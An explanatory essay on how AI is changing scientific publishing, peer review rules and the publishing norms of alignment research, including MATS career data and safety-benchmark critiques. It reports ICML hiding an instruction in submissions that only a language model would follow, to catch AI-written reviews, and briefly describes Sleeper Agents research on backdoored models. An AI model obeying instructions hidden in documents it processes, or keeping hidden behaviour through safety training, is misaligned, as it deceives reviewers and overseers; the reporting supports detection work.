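Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the distortion is real but argued that it is too small to explain their result. Its size depends on the share of papers flagged. In Renault and colleagues' tests, the apparent gain was 17% when they flagged 10% of papers at random and 55% when they flagged 30%. The AI detector flagged 14.7%. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the detector with random flagging at that rate, and output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the detector.

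They also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they compared how much authors with a flagged paper in 2023 produced in the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with a stricter detector, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. This method has no control group, so anything else that raised output after 2022 would count as a gain from AI. Another method, which had a control group, gave a gain of about 7%. That is probably too low, because the control group included people who soon began using AI too.

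These estimates measure slightly different things, but all are well below the original 36% for arXiv. Researchers who use language models probably produce somewhat more papers, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggested. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the models caused even this difference, since researchers with several nearly finished projects may be the most likely to try a writing tool. The data end in June 2024, before AI agents could run experiments and draft a whole paper, so they are a poor guide to output in 2026.

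### Polish and formula papers

Renault and colleagues' objection doesn't affect the other main finding in *Science*, about the quality of the papers. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each text for complexity, based on sentence and word length, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among papers with signs of it. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

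Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often hides weak research. It could also be a sign of carelessness, if authors who check and edit the model's text make it plainer. Or reviewers may dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot, regardless of the quality of the research. Whichever explanation is right, a hurried reader can no longer take sophisticated writing as a sign that the author knows the subject. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI helps most.

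Researchers who adopted AI showed little sign of reading more narrowly. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were slightly more recent and no more famous than before. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after looking for changes such as a narrower range of topics in about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025.

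Some kinds of paper have multiplied. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on thousands of Americans' diets, blood tests and illnesses. In 2025 Tulsi Suchak and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* on papers that used it to link a single factor, such as a nutrient, to a single disease. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 from January to early October 2024.

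The recipe suits automation because the data are free and one paper's text can serve as a template for the next. It also produces many false findings. With 20 possible causes and 10 diseases there are 200 pairs to test, and if none of the causes had any effect, about 10 pairs would still pass the usual significance test by chance, and each could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues found that researchers didn't allow for this risk and often used only some of the survey years without saying why.

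This looks like an extreme form of slicing, in which the papers are cut from a public dataset instead of a single study. But the rise doesn't prove that language models wrote the papers. Companies that sell authorship were using templates before ChatGPT, and people can copy a successful method without AI. Suchak and colleagues also chose a type of paper that they already suspected, so their figures can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

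Published papers also exclude the manuscripts that editors rejected. Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Achim cites their work among studies of AI use in manuscripts and reviews and how it relates to editors' decisions. A journal's own files include rejected manuscripts, but researchers can't tell from them how many were later published elsewhere.

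### A game between authors and reviewers

As papers become easier to write, more are submitted, and reviewers also have less time to check each one. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models how this affects authors. If reviewers can check 1,000 papers properly and 4,000 arrive, they check a quarter and judge the rest by appearance. Suppose an extra hour of research adds at most 1.2 points to a paper's score, while an hour of polishing adds 2 points if nobody checks the paper and none if somebody does. When reviewers check half the papers, an hour of polishing adds 1 point on average, so authors still gain from doing some research. When they check a quarter, it adds 1.5 points, and an author who cares only about the score stops doing research. The conference's prestige doesn't affect this calculation, so a conference can keep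 its reputation for some time after the incentive to do good work has gone.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* adds a choice for the reviewers. Authors can write papers designed to get accepted or do exploratory work with a less certain reception. Reviewers can assess papers carefully or judge them quickly by superficial signs. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work, with one acceptance worth 1. The paper's main example gives these payoffs:

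| Author's choice | If all reviewers are careful | If all reviewers are quick |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |
| Work designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

Careful reviewers get the satisfaction of judging correctly. Quick reviewers save time, and they save more as easily produced papers add to their workload. In the example, quick reviewing becomes more attractive than careful reviewing once more than half of authors design their papers for acceptance. Authors switch to designing papers for acceptance at a lower threshold, when just over a quarter of reviews are quick, because these papers take half as much effort to produce.

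Authors and reviewers copy whichever strategy is more rewarding, and the community settles into one of two stable states: either authors explore and reviewers are careful, or authors write for acceptance and reviewers are quick. The conference accepts 65% of submissions in both states. If a paper designed for acceptance is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one, the value of accepted work per submission is 0.65 in the first state and 0.39 in the second. This 40% loss doesn't show up in a count of papers.

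Once the community is in the bad state, nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. An author who switches to exploratory work sees their payoff fall from 0.55 to 0.25. If the conference paid for careful assessment of half the submissions, exploratory work would earn 0.35 and work designed for acceptance would earn 0.45, so authors still would not switch. They switch only when more than three-quarters of submissions are carefully assessed. Bonuses for careful reviewing have a similar threshold. A temporary bonus can work, but if the conference withdraws it before enough people have switched to sustain the good state, the community returns to the bad one.

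In the model, making papers easier to produce could also destabilize a community that starts in the good state. If people who write for acceptance can submit two papers for every exploratory one, they earn 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 even from careful reviewers, compared with 0.45 for exploratory work.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated the payoffs at a real conference, and different values can reverse the conclusion. If each paper designed for acceptance were worth 1.2 exploratory papers, the "bad" state would be better for science. The model is useful for explaining why a small reform might fail, but not for predicting whether machine learning will end up in either state.

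### New limits on submissions

Conferences and arXiv have responded mainly by making it harder to submit. For each paper they submitted to ICML 2026, authors had to nominate one qualified person among them as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or help run the conference, according to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues). Reviewers handled about five or six papers each, and those who neglected the job risked having all their own submissions rejected. The rule makes authors do some of the reviewing that their papers require, but they can still choose whom to nominate, and ICML told them it wouldn't penalise them for nominating an unqualified person in good faith. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) treats the choice under a similar ICLR rule as a mathematical problem.

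Zhong calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison", because people who can't refuse will do the minimum. To catch reviewers who had left the work to AI, ICML's chairs hid an instruction in every submission, visible only to a language model, to include in the review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. They report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that the phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use AI. The chairs rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers. They admit that the trick is easy to avoid and may catch only the most careless.

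ICML also tried to discourage what the chairs call "thinly sliced contributions", many small variations on one theme. An author with several related submissions had to cite and discuss each of them in the others and give reviewers copies. Authors can still split a study under this rule, but reviewers can see that they have done so, as editors in medicine have long wanted. The rule applies only to papers that the same author submits to ICML at the same time, so a team can avoid it by sending the papers to different conferences or putting different names on them.

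ICLR's stricter rules for 2027 let each author submit at most one paper that has no author eligible to review, and one earlier paper at any of about two dozen major venues makes someone eligible, according to ICLR's author guidelines. The rule mostly affects newcomers who submit several papers. ICLR's chairs say that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no eligible reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of these came from people with more than one such paper. Even after the chairs removed a quarter of these submissions, reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. But the chairs also found excellent work among them, and a newcomer with two good papers of this kind must now hold one back.

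A newcomer can get around the limit by adding an eligible co-author. The chairs acknowledge that established researchers could offer their names in return for authorship. Under whole counting, an added author takes no credit away from the others, so the newcomer loses little and the established researcher gains a paper. A second rule limits everyone to 20 papers, which at least restricts how often one person can do this.

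arXiv turned to personal recommendations. Since 21 January 2026, an address at a reputable institution has no longer been enough for a first submission, and newcomers need the endorsement of an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Mathematicians can still get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author posted, as arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page explains. The rule should stop some of the people who used to sign up with a university address and post AI-written papers. It does nothing about authors who already have access, and newcomers can look for a friendly endorser or join someone else's paper first. It also makes life harder for honest beginners who don't know anyone in the field.

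People who already have access to arXiv risk a one-year suspension if there is undeniable evidence that they posted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). After that, their papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will take them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The penalty gives authors a good reason to check their references, but a worthless paper with correct references avoids it.

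Limits on papers per author are older than these measures. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) reports that conferences including CVPR, AAAI and KDD had adopted limits of 7 to 25. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded 20 papers in 2026, so a limit of 20 can't reduce the total number of papers much. A prolific supervisor can also comply by leaving their name off some papers. That would make publication lists more honest if the supervisor had done little work on those papers, but otherwise it would hide a real contribution.

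In *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, Shah criticises such limits because they count each paper in full against every co-author, however many people share the work. His alternative resembles fractional counting, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has adopted a version of it. Someone who writes alone can submit two papers a year, while someone who always has eight co-authors can submit nine. This rewards adding names. An author could go from two papers to nine by listing eight friends who do no work, but the friends would use up their own allowances for the year.

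### What committees could read instead

Most of these rules make papers harder to submit without changing what employers reward. ICLR's chairs say that acceptance helps institutions decide on jobs, tenure and grants because a paper's impact often takes years to appear. As long as committees count acceptances, authors will keep looking for ways around the limits. In late 2026 researchers were arguing about what else committees could use, and their proposals differed mainly in who would do the checking.

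AI has made reading scientists' papers a less reliable way to judge their work, although supporters of narrative CVs and short publication lists have wanted committees to do this for years. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit of automated research systems in which an auditor who saw only the finished manuscripts detected hidden faults, such as selective reporting, with 53.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the auditor also had the code and work records. The audit used a test set built for the purpose, so a committee might do better or worse. But the result suggests that committees should ask for the records behind two or three papers instead of a longer list. A narrative CV alone wouldn't help much, because AI can also write one.

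A proposal by You and colleagues would have AI do more of the checking, by running the code and testing the claims instead of imitating a reviewer's opinion. Achim's model supports investing in better checking and early screening, and also suggests submission fees that depend on how much a paper attempts. Fees might discourage bulk submissions, but they would fall hardest on researchers without grants. Zhong proposes giving credit for reviewing, with one point for an ordinary review, two for an emergency one and three more for an outstanding one. Researchers could spend the points on benefits such as free conference registration. If employers also counted the points, researchers would have a reason to produce reviews in bulk, which AI makes easy too.

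*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* goes furthest, proposing that publication be only the start of the assessment. Authors would list their main claims and how to test them, and other researchers could earn rewards for reproducing a result, refuting it or documenting a correction. A committee could then see which of a candidate's claims had held up when tested. Experts would still have to judge the many conceptual contributions that have no quick test. Researchers could also build a good record by sticking to small claims that are easy to confirm, and the paper recommends that any trial of the scheme check whether these crowd out harder questions.

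## The dispute over writing alignment research for machine learning conferences, 2020 to 2025

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. Much of it is ordinary machine learning, and its researchers need conference papers for the same reasons as their colleagues. But part of the field grew up outside universities, among people who feared a future system far more capable than humans could escape human control. Some of them think writing for conferences draws researchers away from that problem. Their critics think avoiding conferences has let weak and repetitive work go unchallenged.

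### Where alignment research appears

Alignment researchers publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and post preprints on arXiv. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, also release their own reports. The Alignment Journal is one attempt to offer peer review designed for the field.

Many researchers also write for LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, or for its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that authors join the Alignment Forum by earning "significant trust" from existing members, for example with good posts on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough to join. The Effective Altruism Forum, which belongs to a philanthropic movement that funds much of the field, hosts similar discussions.

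The same alignment research can appear as both a forum post and a paper. For example, the classification of Goodhart's law into four types began as a forum post by Scott Garrabrant. David Manheim pressed for a paper, and he, Garrabrant and their editors spent about a hundred hours extending and polishing the work. The dispute is about whether researchers should turn posts into papers more often, and whether expecting to do so changes what they study.

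### The charge against papers

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a March 2022 post by PabloAMC, called for alignment to become a respected academic field with more peer-reviewed papers. Simon Skade, who had started doing alignment research the month before, objected in a comment. He wrote that because academics have to publish, they focus on what they can do with current systems and "goodhart on some subproblems that don't take that long to solve". He thought this kept them from trying to understand the core difficulties.

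Present alignment methods rely on people judging whether a model has behaved well, which stops working when people can't follow what the model is doing. A doctoral student with four months until a conference deadline could test a training method that cuts a model's harmful answers on a benchmark from 8% to 5%, or she could ask whether any method based on human approval would work on a model that can fool its judges. The first project will probably give her a paper, while the second may give her nothing to show after a year.

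Skade's argument depends on conferences having little room for the second kind of project, but they do accept some conceptual work. *The Off-Switch Game* showed that a robot unsure of what its owner wants can have a reason to let the owner switch it off. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proved that, in certain environments, most goals make it best to keep many options open. Both appeared at major AI conferences. But these two examples don't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected, or how many projects people never started.

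He also assumes that the pressure to publish is what keeps people from working on the core difficulties. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post, estimates that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world and says that hardly any were tackling the central problem. It says many were doing theory with little connection to real models, while most of the others did loosely related work or developed techniques that would fail on superhuman systems. Much of that theory appeared on forums, where nobody needed a conference's approval. If the post is right, avoiding conferences isn't enough to get people working on the central problem, perhaps because nobody knows how to start on it.

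Finally, the charge is weaker if current systems resemble the ones that will matter. Skade expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to run on something other than transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. He thought some principles would still carry over. PabloAMC replied that deep learning looked like the only viable path to AGI. The leading systems of 2025 were still large language models, so studying current models seems more relevant than it did in 2022. It could still miss problems that appear only when a model is more capable than the people supervising it.

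A funder could test the charge by giving similar researchers the same money and requiring a randomly chosen group of them to publish every year. Experts disagree about which problems are central, so the funder should first ask each researcher which problem they consider most important. After three years, it could check how many in each group were still working on the problem they had named. Nobody seems to have run such a test. The closest evidence comes from tenure in other fields, where academics' work became more novel only gradually after the pressure eased.

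### What papers force researchers to do

PabloAMC admitted that academia is slow and obsessed with credentials, with races to publish and poor peer review, but argued that writing papers makes researchers offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and brings them feedback. In reply to Skade, PabloAMC accepted that some people would chase the measure, but thought a little of this would be better than the current state of the field, which could hardly measure its progress. This is a reasonable answer to a simple appeal to Goodhart's law, because a flawed target can still do good if people would otherwise have no idea whether they were making progress.

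Lukas Gloor, another commenter, warned that if researchers simplify alignment too much in order to find concrete problems, they will solve the easy version and think the real problem is easy too. He suspected that anyone who could simplify it well might already have done the hardest part. Jaime Sevilla proposed that the alignment community define the problems and academics solve them. His model was ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that gave computer scientists a clear target. A neural network called AlexNet won it decisively in 2012.

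Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, doubted that academics were better at solving even well-defined problems. He said that most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a neural network, had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla answered that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. These examples concern where people work rather than where they publish, since company researchers can submit papers to NeurIPS and professors can write blog posts.

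In March 2023, David Krueger turned the argument to publishing itself in a LessWrong post titled "Publish or Perish". He was then an assistant professor at Cambridge, with seven doctoral students and a group that worked on aligning deep learning systems, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. His post condensed several conversations with safety researchers outside academia, who told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. He answered that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom had useful expertise. He concluded that perhaps funders should pay only those who produced work that outsiders could read and assess.

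Krueger also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to approach them personally and stronger outsiders don't make their work obsolete. Commenters pointed out that anyone can read a forum post for free. One offered a simpler explanation, that people exaggerate the downsides of academic writing and peer review because they find them tedious. Krueger said he was describing the effects of the practice, not accusing anyone of bad motives. His evidence was a stylised memory of a few conversations, which can't show how common these attitudes were.

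Manheim defended him with an argument from economics. Writing a paper takes the author's time and effort, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who ask only whether a paper is worth their own time will write too few. He added that people who never submit their work can easily believe they are making progress when they are repeating something they haven't read, and that peer reviewers would soon tell them.

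Some evidence supports this. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic venues and reinvent existing methods. The NeurIPS experiments also suggested that reviewers recognise poor papers better than good ones, and Manheim's argument requires only that they recognise poor ones. But the complaints don't show how often duplication happens. Specialists could count how many forum posts in a random sample repeat published results, then do the same for conference papers on similar subjects.

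Papers may also earn alignment researchers the trust of other academics. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the alignment community as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion. By 2025 she called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. More papers could have contributed to this change, but so could ChatGPT, which made powerful AI easier to imagine. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicted in 2023 that academia's share of the field would grow simply because most researchers work there and most funders are used to paying for academic research.

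### How much did academics already contribute?

In 2020 *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post by the Effective Altruism Forum user technicalities, argued that the many academics in neighbouring fields contribute a lot to alignment. That would be surprising if academic incentives led researchers away from it. Academics who make image classifiers harder to fool, or who study why a network gives a certain answer, may help with alignment without thinking about superhuman AI.

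The estimate started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied their number by the share of their work that was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that makes AI more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps long-term alignment.

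If there are 90,000 academics, C is 90%, S is 5%, and both overlaps are 10%, the relevant share is 0.9% + 0.5% = 1.4%, or the work of 1,260 people. technicalities treated this work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of 252 dedicated researchers. For comparison, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and technicalities knew of 37 who worked full-time.

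The result depends heavily on how much useful work is lost when people chase academic rewards instead of trying to solve the problem. One commenter thought the loss might be as little as 10% or as much as 98%.

| Discount on academic work | Equivalent dedicated researchers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,134 |
| 80% | 252 |
| 98% | 25 |

The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the discount should be well above 80%, because he believed dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work. The post listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and he named two from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that seemed more important. Later, technicalities judged that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound, and asked for any measure of productivity that could replace the headcount.

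The estimate is a good reason not to ignore academics, since even a small fraction of such a large field could matter. But it doesn't measure how badly academic incentives distort their work, because it includes that distortion in a guessed discount.

### The price of a paper

Byrnes replied to Krueger that researchers already have too much reason to produce visible signs of progress, because these bring jobs, grants and status. He thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for working things out and explaining them to other alignment researchers. He suggested that a blog post without insider jargon might reach as many machine learning researchers as a conference paper, since few people read the average paper closely. Anyone who needed something more formal could post a preprint and skip peer review.

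Byrnes offered his own experience as evidence. In two years he had made his ideas known to many neuroscientists through blog posts, emails, a talk and a podcast, without publishing a peer-reviewed neuroscience paper. Manheim answered that Byrnes had a PhD and was unusually active in approaching people, and that a beginner with no PhD might find it hard to be taken seriously without papers. He agreed that a preprint brings many of the benefits of a paper, although it attracts less feedback.

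Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that delay is another reason to avoid conferences. He said even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". But researchers can avoid that delay by posting a preprint, so it is a weak argument against also submitting the paper to a conference.

A preprint can also take a lot of work. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing a forum post on why people study the theory of idealised agents. Turning it into an arXiv paper took him another 89 hours, and took Manheim, who helped, 20 to 60. Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations had improved it, but that struggling with margins and academic style had not.

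Whether converting a post into a preprint is worthwhile depends on the size of the project. If the research takes 200 hours, the post 20 and the conversion 130, the preprint raises the total from 220 to 350 hours and has to be about 60% more useful than the post to justify the time. If the research takes 1,000 hours, the total rises from 1,020 to 1,150, and the preprint has to be only 13% more useful. Byrnes's objection is strong for a small idea and fairly weak for a year's work, unless the need to publish also changes what the researcher works on that year.

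arXiv doesn't accept everything either. It rejected an interpretability study by Neel Nanda when he submitted his blog post as a plain PDF, and again after he had it properly typeset. It also rejected a book-length series by Byrnes, who put it on another site. Since arXiv tightened its endorsement rule in January 2026, a newcomer with no contacts in the field has had even more trouble using it.

A funder could settle much of this dispute fairly cheaply by choosing 100 promising forum posts, paying editors to turn a random half into preprints, and submitting some of those to conferences. After two years, it could count how many outsiders had built on each piece of work, and how many serious errors or earlier versions of the same idea people had found. Citations alone would be a poor measure, because a preprint is easier to cite than a blog post even if nobody learns more from it.

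### What forums reward

Researchers who leave the conferences still face targets. Contributors to LessWrong have warned that a forum without agreed standards of rigour rewards people for coining terms, announcing new research directions, using impressive mathematics and winning insiders' approval.

A new term can bring its author credit, a little like a citation. If other people adopt it, they link to the post that introduced it and the author becomes known for the idea, even if an older word would have done. Mathematics can impress readers who have no time to check it, but a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power may be correct and still not help with any system that people can build. Some authors make the opposite mistake and write many philosophical arguments without running an experiment.

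Approval may be the most powerful of these targets, because it can define what counts as good work. If readers can't judge research for themselves, they may rely on the opinion of a few respected people. Newcomers then earn respect by doing work those people like, and later judge others by the same standard. Conference reviewers can also push authors toward fashionable work, but authors don't know who will review them, so it is harder to write for one person's taste.

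Transformer, whose main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, describes conditions in which this could easily happen. Funders and researchers often work in the same few buildings, and many are friends or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics had joined in because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients and "there is free pizza". But interpretability is also popular at conferences, and people may study it because they expect it to work, so its growth isn't clear evidence that researchers are following fashions on the forums.

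Many alignment researchers believe that their work could prevent a catastrophe, which should make them less willing to publish something useless to advance their careers. But standards may still fall, as they did in the simulation of careful and hasty labs, where nobody was trying to game the system. A forum could select for popular styles of research in the same way if funders support people who write popular posts and those people then mentor newcomers.

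Likes on social media are another, more obvious target. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. He said researchers have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if their standing depends on likes. Likes arrive within hours, before anyone can reproduce an experiment, so they are probably a worse guide to quality than even noisy peer review.

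Researchers at AI companies also have to satisfy their employers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former researcher said the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts from one company. If they are accurate, even a safety researcher there who ignored conference deadlines could still choose topics according to what the company would let them publish.

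Nobody has measured how strongly forums reward the wrong things. One way to start would be to have specialists who had never used the forums judge posts from several years ago, with authors' names and votes hidden. If the posts with the most votes scored no better than the rest, that would suggest that votes had been measuring something other than quality, though the specialists' judgments would also reflect the tastes of their own field.

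## What alignment careers reward and what gets published, 2023 to 2026

Most of the argument about alignment researchers and conferences rests on opinion. Better evidence would show which achievements get people jobs and grants, and what they publish as a result. Some of that evidence comes from MATS, one of the best-known routes into alignment research, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with about 100 mentors.

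### What MATS counts

MATS publicises its alumni's papers, their citations and an h-index for the whole programme. If 30 fellows each write one paper that receives 30 citations, each fellow has an h-index of 1, but the programme's h-index is 30. The programme's index tends to rise as more people take part, so it is a poor measure of whether a typical fellow does better work than before.

MATS also has data on individuals. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of papers and citations, with 584 entries from cohorts 5 to 9, to try to identify which applicants go on to publish. It calls publication a "narrow outcome" that misses other kinds of impact. It gives no evidence that MATS selects applicants for how likely they are to publish. If MATS did, it could raise its publication figures without teaching anyone anything, by admitting people who would have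 published anyway.

There is firmer information about how MATS chose fellows for summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied. MATS (2026) reviewed that process in order to design the next one. For experimental research, language models graded the applicants, and MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics made up 7% of the total. MATS left the research grade unchanged if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience came from an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A researcher with a grade of 90 in a distant field would therefore get 54, less than someone with a grade of 60 and direct experience. The top 600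 or so applicants went on to the mentors, who made their own rankings.

The formula has no separate term for publications, though the graders may have treated papers as a sign of research skill. It favours people who can already build machine learning systems and have worked on similar problems. That makes sense when participants have only a few months to run experiments, and MATS has a separate track for theory. But if most places go to the experimental track, this kind of selection will produce more studies of current models, regardless of what conferences reward.

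### What alumni publish

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 68% had published alignment research during the programme or since. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication, at 45%. The data are self-reported, and more successful alumni may have been more likely to reply.

The survey also asked what difference the programme had made, so respondents had to guess how their careers would have gone without it. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't exist without MATS, while only 8% said MATS had made it much better. Taken at face value, these answers mean the programme did more to get work published than to greatly improve it. That may be what beginners need, since someone who has never finished a project can't yet produce an excellent one.

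A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked specifically about top-tier conferences. The table converts the percentages that MATS gives for separate cohorts back into numbers of people and combines them.

| | Cohorts 4 to 6 | Cohorts 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 43 | 63 |
| Had published anything | 34 (79%) | 34 (54%) |
| Had a paper at a top-tier conference | 20 (47%) | 15 (24%) |

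Cohort 8 took place in 2025, so many of its members had hardly had time to submit a paper and receive a decision. The lower figures for recent cohorts therefore don't mean that standards fell. Across all cohorts, about half of those who had published had no paper at a top conference. Alignment researchers can evidently start publishing without one, though some of these people may have had papers under review.

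The survey would be more useful if it showed whether people with conference papers got better jobs. MATS lists employers, but the figures are hard to believe. They place nearly everyone in cohort 8 at an AI safety organisation and nearly everyone at a frontier laboratory, while the accompanying text gives much lower figures for safety organisations. Even reliable data would not by themselves show whether papers led to jobs, because able researchers are more likely both to get papers accepted and to get hired. Studies of tenure have the same problem.

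Among the ways alumni also said MATS had helped them, better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS concluded that connections and credentials matter most and that people name skills less often, which contradicts its own table. Adding the résumé and reference counts together would put credentials ahead of skills, but it may count some people twice. A stronger résumé also needn't mean a paper, since a selective fellowship is a credential too.

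### What employers say they want

One respondent to the 2024 survey told MATS that the skills and workshop paper they took from the programme "led directly to me getting a job in AI alignment". Workshop papers are usually shorter than main conference papers and easier to get accepted, so this account suggests that a modest publication can be enough. Another respondent planned to start with the "quicker, tractable" items on a list of about ten ideas, and didn't want to write something up that would get upvotes on LessWrong and then be forgotten. Starting with quick projects could reflect career pressure, but it is also ordinary good advice for a beginner.

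Employers' stated criteria allow for several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's careers page has told applicants to put independent research, an insightful blog post or a substantial open-source contribution at the top of their résumé. Its advertisements for alignment researchers have also listed experience of writing research papers as an advantage. These criteria don't show what decides between two good candidates. An employer could easily test whether a paper's venue affects shortlisting by hiding the venue from a random half of application readers and checking whether the two groups choose different candidates.

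The founders of the Alignment Journal think formal publication still matters. They wrote in their 2026 plans for the journal that workshops don't provide formal publications for career progression, and that universities don't reward experts for reviewing forum posts. The founders had a stake in this claim, since they were about to offer formal publications themselves. It is most plausible for researchers who want academic posts, where committees outside the field have to judge them. A company that already employs alignment researchers can instead ask one of them to read the applicant's work.

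### Where influential work appears

Counting alignment publications is difficult because many of them aren't papers. A collection of alignment writing from 2022 held 707 manuscripts from arXiv, 372 manuscripts from elsewhere, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, so forum posts alone outnumbered full-length papers by about two to one. But a post that took an afternoon counts as much in those totals as a paper that took a year, and the field has changed too much since ChatGPT's release to assume that the ratio still holds.

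Some of the most influential work of the following years was never published at a conference. In 2023 two teams reported closely related results with sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. Anthropic published its study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on its own website. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted theirs as a preprint, and ICLR accepted it for 2024. Researchers took up both studies. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 preprint, Anthropic researchers and others trained models with hidden bad behaviour that survived safety training.

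Conference acceptance may still affect a paper's influence. Anthropic has a large audience for anything it releases and can examine its models in ways that outsiders can't. A student at a little-known university has neither advantage and may need a conference acceptance to get a paper read. These cases were also memorable successes, and equally good reports that nobody noticed are much harder to find.

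### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

If conferences reward higher benchmark scores, alignment researchers have a reason to work on whatever safety benchmarks measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether such benchmarks measure safety at all, or mostly a model's general capabilities. They called it safetywashing to present a gain in general capabilities as progress on safety.

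"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capabilities score per model, using a statistical method called principal component analysis. This score explained about three quarters of the variation between models. The paper then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. Suppose five models rank from 1 to 5 on capability, and a truthfulness test puts them in the same order except that the third and fourth change places. The rank correlation is 0.9, so the test adds almost no information to the capabilities score.

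Scores on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for tests of moral judgement and of how well chatbots satisfy users. Measures of bias and of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, correlated much less with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they have more of that knowledge.

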